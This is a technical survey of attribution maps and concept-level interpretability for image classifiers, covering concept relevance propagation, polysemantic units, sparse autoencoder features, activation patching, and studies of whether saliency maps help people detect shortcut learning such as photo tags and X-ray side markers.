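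The method evidently found units tied to the right-hand light, but they weren't necessary for the classification because the other light was enough. Position may also explain much of the shift, since a receptive field that covers one light often doesn't cover the other. The example therefore doesn't show that the units stand for the concept "traffic light".

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, work in the other direction, from a channel to the pixels. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes each unit's credit back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. An input that supplied 3 of a unit's total of 4 gets three quarters of that unit's credit. Concept relevance propagation keeps only one channel's credit at a chosen layer and passes it back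 to the pixels. This produces a map for that channel, and the map's values sum to the channel's score. Adding the columns for a channel's units in the table of pixels and units behind conductance gives a gradient-based equivalent of this map.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. The channel maps separated a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from two kinds of "dots" on the body, and a dotted texture ranked first by score. The researchers chose these names based on their interpretation of example images.

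Achtibat and colleagues choose those examples by a channel's relevance to a class rather than by its activation. Relevance can distinguish channels whose activations alone would suggest that they have the same role. In a version of VGG-16, for example, four channels all respond to buttons and keys. For "remote control", the two that respond to round buttons had positive scores, one that responds to keyboard keys had a negative score, and the fourth had no score. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed.

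### Channels that respond to several things

One of the channels Achtibat and colleagues examined, number 361 in a late layer of VGG-16, responds to fine white strokes. It helps the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers, because many training photographs of these objects carry a faint watermark. It also helps the network recognise pumas, by their whiskers, and spiders' webs. If the channel had a high score for a watermarked photograph of a cat, the score could come from the whiskers, the watermark or both. A map for the channel would distinguish them, but only because they are in different places. Deleting the channel to stop the network from relying on watermarks could damage its recognition of pumas.

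Example images can hide the mixture of concepts that a neuron responds to. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Inputs that activate the neuron more weakly are often very different, so a label based on the top images may not fit the photograph being examined. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts.

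Another approach, *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024), separates the meanings of a mixed neuron by splitting it into several "virtual" neurons according to which earlier units activate it. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, this produced more coherent groups of example images than sorting by the neurons' activations did.

Researchers disagree about how mixed single units are. The best-known example is a unit in Inception v1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it.

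Cammarata's broader figures come from language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimates for the newer Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent have one main role, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against reading the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

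Even if Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car unit has a single meaning, a V shape, someone who had seen only the cats among its example images would mislabel it. They would take a high score on a photograph of a cat as evidence that the network had used a cat's face, when it would be evidence that the network had used a V shape.

### Sparse features instead of channels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called features, in the space of a layer's activations, usually many more than the layer has channels. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately by combining only a few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a clearer meaning than a channel does.

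Attribution works much as before. A feature's direction gives how much each channel changes as the feature gets stronger, so the feature's gradient is a weighted sum of the channels' gradients. Suppose the logit is twice the first channel minus the second, the activations are 4 and 2, and the baseline is zero. The autoencoder has a feature A that raises both channels equally and a feature B that raises the first and lowers the second. Three units of A and one of B reproduce the activations exactly.

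| Parts | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 8 and −2 | 6 |
| Features A and B | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Features A and B, with an imperfect reconstruction | 2.8 and 3, plus 0.2 for the error | 6 |

Completeness holds for features only if the reconstruction error also gets a share. In the last row, the autoencoder finds 2.8 units of A instead of 3, and a report that lists only the features would leave out what the missing 0.2 units contribute to the logit. A large error share means that the network uses something the autoencoder has not captured.

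Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025), in *From What to How*, applied this kind of attribution to several versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on individual predictions, and checked whether the feature responds to what one would expect for that prediction. Features with a large effect and an unexpected meaning may indicate faults. They found hundreds of these, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text visible in the image and quirks of the dataset. Classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations were more prone to spurious correlations than CLIP's own comparison of images with text.

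In vision transformers, a feature of the class token does not belong to any patch, so its meaning is hard to see. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to find the patch features that support it, then shifts the patches in the combined direction of those features and reconstructs an image from the result. People can interpret this image more directly than a set of examples, but it also depends on how the reconstruction model fills in details.

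Sparse autoencoder features may not always be worth the extra model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This may not hold for image classifiers, particularly for convolutional channels.

### Did the network use the concept?

Suppose a channel labelled "pointed ear" has a high score for "cat". Concluding that the network used the ear requires evidence that the ear activated the channel in this photograph and that this activation raised the "cat" logit. The label is evidence for the first and the score for the second, but both can mislead. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats what a feature appears to represent as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

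The simplest experiment is to switch the channel off by setting it to zero. Achtibat and colleagues did this, one channel after another, with the 20 channels most responsible for the watermark on a photograph of a safe. The channels had contributed to the prediction, as their scores indicated, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares changes to the image with changes to the features, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Blurring the regions where selected features were active lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction. Blurring removes everything the network could detect in a region, whereas suppressing a feature leaves the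 other features there unchanged. The evidence in these regions was therefore probably spread over many features.

Activation patching replaces activations with those from another image instead of setting them to zero. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used it on a vision transformer that counts objects, with one image of objects A and B and another of only A. Replacing A's activations in middle layers of the two-object run with those from the one-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1. Object A was present in both images, so labelling those activations "object A" would have missed the information about the count.

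The same technique can test both steps of the argument about the ear. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 9, and covering the ear lowers it to 5. The experimenter then reruns the covered photograph with the channel's activations restored to their values from the original. If the logit rises to 8, restoring the channel has recovered 3 of the 4 lost points. If it stays at 5, restoring the channel recovers nothing, and the argument about the ear is much weaker. This test is informative even at the layer just before the logits, where resetting a channel by itself would only reproduce its score.

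The reverse experiment keeps the ear visible and gives the channel its activations from the covered photograph. The two experiments can disagree when channels duplicate one another. If two channels detect the ear and either is enough, restoring one in the covered photograph brings the logit back to 9, but replacing one in the original photograph leaves it at 9. Replacing both lowers it to 5. As with resetting activations, a surprising result may reflect an unfamiliar combination of activations rather than the channel's normal role.

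## Do the maps help people find a network's faults?

Attribution maps have exposed some classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC photographs. For some pictures, its maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, which nobody had noticed among the collection's 9,963 images.

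Editing photographs confirmed the fault. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection, whose maps highlighted the horse and rider. The faulty classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network, and the maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation rather than gradient SHAP.

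DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found something similar using expected gradients, the method behind SHAP's gradient explainer. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, in the same way as several published systems. The positive images came from scientific figures and websites and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

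DeGrave and colleagues therefore had reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at the maps. With negative X-rays as the background set, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the patients' shoulders, the image edges, arrows drawn on the images, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

Researchers tested the effect of the side markers by swapping them between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much for the positive image, and only four raised them more for the negative one.

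In both studies, the cue was small, visible and separate from what the classifier was supposed to recognise. The researchers used the maps to decide where to edit, and the edits showed that the classifier used the cue. Maps can also reveal shortcuts that a test at another hospital would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in the Spanish data, so a network could rely on them and still do well on that data.

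Lapuschkin and colleagues missed another fault when they looked through maps by eye. Their network needed square images, so the software padded the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers noticed this only after software had grouped the maps by similarity, which let them examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

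### Known and unknown faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with faults they had chosen in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a cue, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, to the training images of one age group. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that group for more than 85 per cent of them.

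They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for integrated gradients with a black baseline:

| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with the cue, against a map of the cue alone | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Faulty against sound network, images with the cue | 0.53 | 0.47 |
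| Faulty against sound network, images without the cue | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The maps marked the tag but not the blur. They could also suggest a fault that a network did not have. On tagged images, the sound network's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to a map of the tag alone, although that network did not rely on the tag.

The last row represents someone who doesn't know about the cue and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. By their own scale, however, 0.35 is only weak similarity, so the fault did change the maps. But in practice a user rarely has a sound network for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, but its automatic measure does not show whether people would notice the difference.

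Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for faulty networks was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible false cues. The maps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the networks.

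Only one group rejected them, with a median of 2. These participants had been warned and saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names. The study with people did not include integrated gradients, and neither part tested gradient SHAP.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues got a better result for maps. They recruited 1,150 people to learn how a network behaves and then predict its answers for new images. During training, participants saw photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They did not see the maps during the test. The table shows accuracy relative to people who trained without maps, and asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

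| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to work this out for themselves, so maps can help people discover an unfamiliar fault. But this cue filled much of the picture and appeared often, and the network misclassified half of the examples. A hospital tag on a few X-rays would be much harder to discover.

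No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, which matters most when the two classes look alike. Their study did not test gradient SHAP.

The evidence suggests that maps are more useful for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can pick images that contain the tag, compute maps for the class it goes with, and then remove the tag. But controlled studies give only limited support for this, since the warning did not change the median rating with SmoothGrad maps.

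Some faults don't show up in a map of the misclassified image. In an example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network mistook a sheep for a cow because it had learned to rely on a red patch in its training images. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because the test photograph did not contain it. Gradient SHAP might mark the place where the patch was missing if the background set included images with the patch, but a user would still have to work out why an ordinary part of the photograph mattered.

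Other faults have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for differences in sharpness and contrast between X-rays with and without COVID-19. Each network in the search was trained to detect one of these properties. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic network could use the same property as a shortcut. The search found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach needs no maps, but it too finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

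### Spotting individual mistakes

Even a sound network makes mistakes, and a map might help people catch them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a network had classified photographs correctly. All participants saw the network's answer and its confidence. Nguyen and colleagues dropped integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so the results below cover only other methods.

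| Also shown | Correct judgements, ImageNet (per cent) | Correct judgements, dog breeds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the score | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images from the predicted class | 76.1 | 57.2 |

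These figures include many difficult photographs and some that the researchers altered to fool the network. For a normal mix of ImageNet photographs, maps raised accuracy from 84.8 per cent to at most 88.8 per cent. But the map made without the classifier also helped, so at least part of the benefit probably came from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the network's answer.

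A newer study, *MorphoSHAP* (2026), showed 43 participants a map and the part of the photograph it selected, and asked them to name the object. It did not include gradient SHAP, but it did include PartitionSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for regions without using gradients. The task tests whether a map picks out a recognisable object, so a correct map of the husky network would do badly because it would show snow.

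### Maps in the hands of doctors

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared maps from seven methods with the areas that radiologists had marked. The methods included integrated gradients but not gradient SHAP. All seven located disease less accurately than radiologists did, and Grad-CAM generally came closest.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap between Grad-CAM, which located at most 57.5 per cent of findings, and radiologists, who located 88.8 per cent. They also tested whether maps could reveal errors automatically, using 303,768 decisions from each of two networks at three sites. They measured how strongly each map's attribution was concentrated in a given region of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector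 based on the network's confidence.

The detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relationship between concentration and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so a rule learned at the first made the detector worse at the second. Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring the network's confidence instead. Their localisation result is for Grad-CAM and may not hold for gradient SHAP.

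According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, clinicians tend to rate maps favourably, but the most rigorous studies are less encouraging about how much the maps help. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the network's answer and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the explanations, 31 per cent were for the worse.

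Clinicians do not always rate the maps favourably either. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), none of seven radiologists agreed that the maps were specific enough. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave maps the lowest average score of the explanations they saw. Some complained that the maps highlighted obvious boundaries and missed the nearby areas where surgery is most dangerous.

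*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they used Grad-CAM maps, and they read the images about 25 per cent faster. But they always read the images without maps first, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time. A fairer test would vary the order and include a condition with the network's answer but no map.

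### What SHAP maps show in a malaria study

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used SHAP's gradient explainer on networks that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. They show maps of one infected cell for three convolutional networks, all about 96 per cent accurate. The attributions are concentrated around the parasite for EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 but scattered across the image for ResNet-18. Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest that the first two networks have learned more compact and medically relevant features.

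One cell is too little evidence for that. The scatter could also come from noisy gradients, in which case it would reveal little about what ResNet-18 had learned. The integrated gradients map for ResNet-18 was scattered too, but much of the same noise would affect it, so the agreement does not rule out noise as the cause.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi also ran insertion and deletion tests on 100 images, using patches of 16 by 16 pixels. All the attribution methods beat a random order, which is evidence that the highlighted patches affect the networks' output. However, the tests don't measure whether the networks recognise parasites. If infected cells were stained differently, a network could rely on the stain, and a map that correctly highlighted stained patches would pass both tests.

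The images all come from one institution with standardised staining, so high accuracy on the test set does not rule out such a shortcut. A more direct check would be to paste either parasites or other patches from the same infected cells into images of healthy cells, and compare the effects. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test with the side markers.
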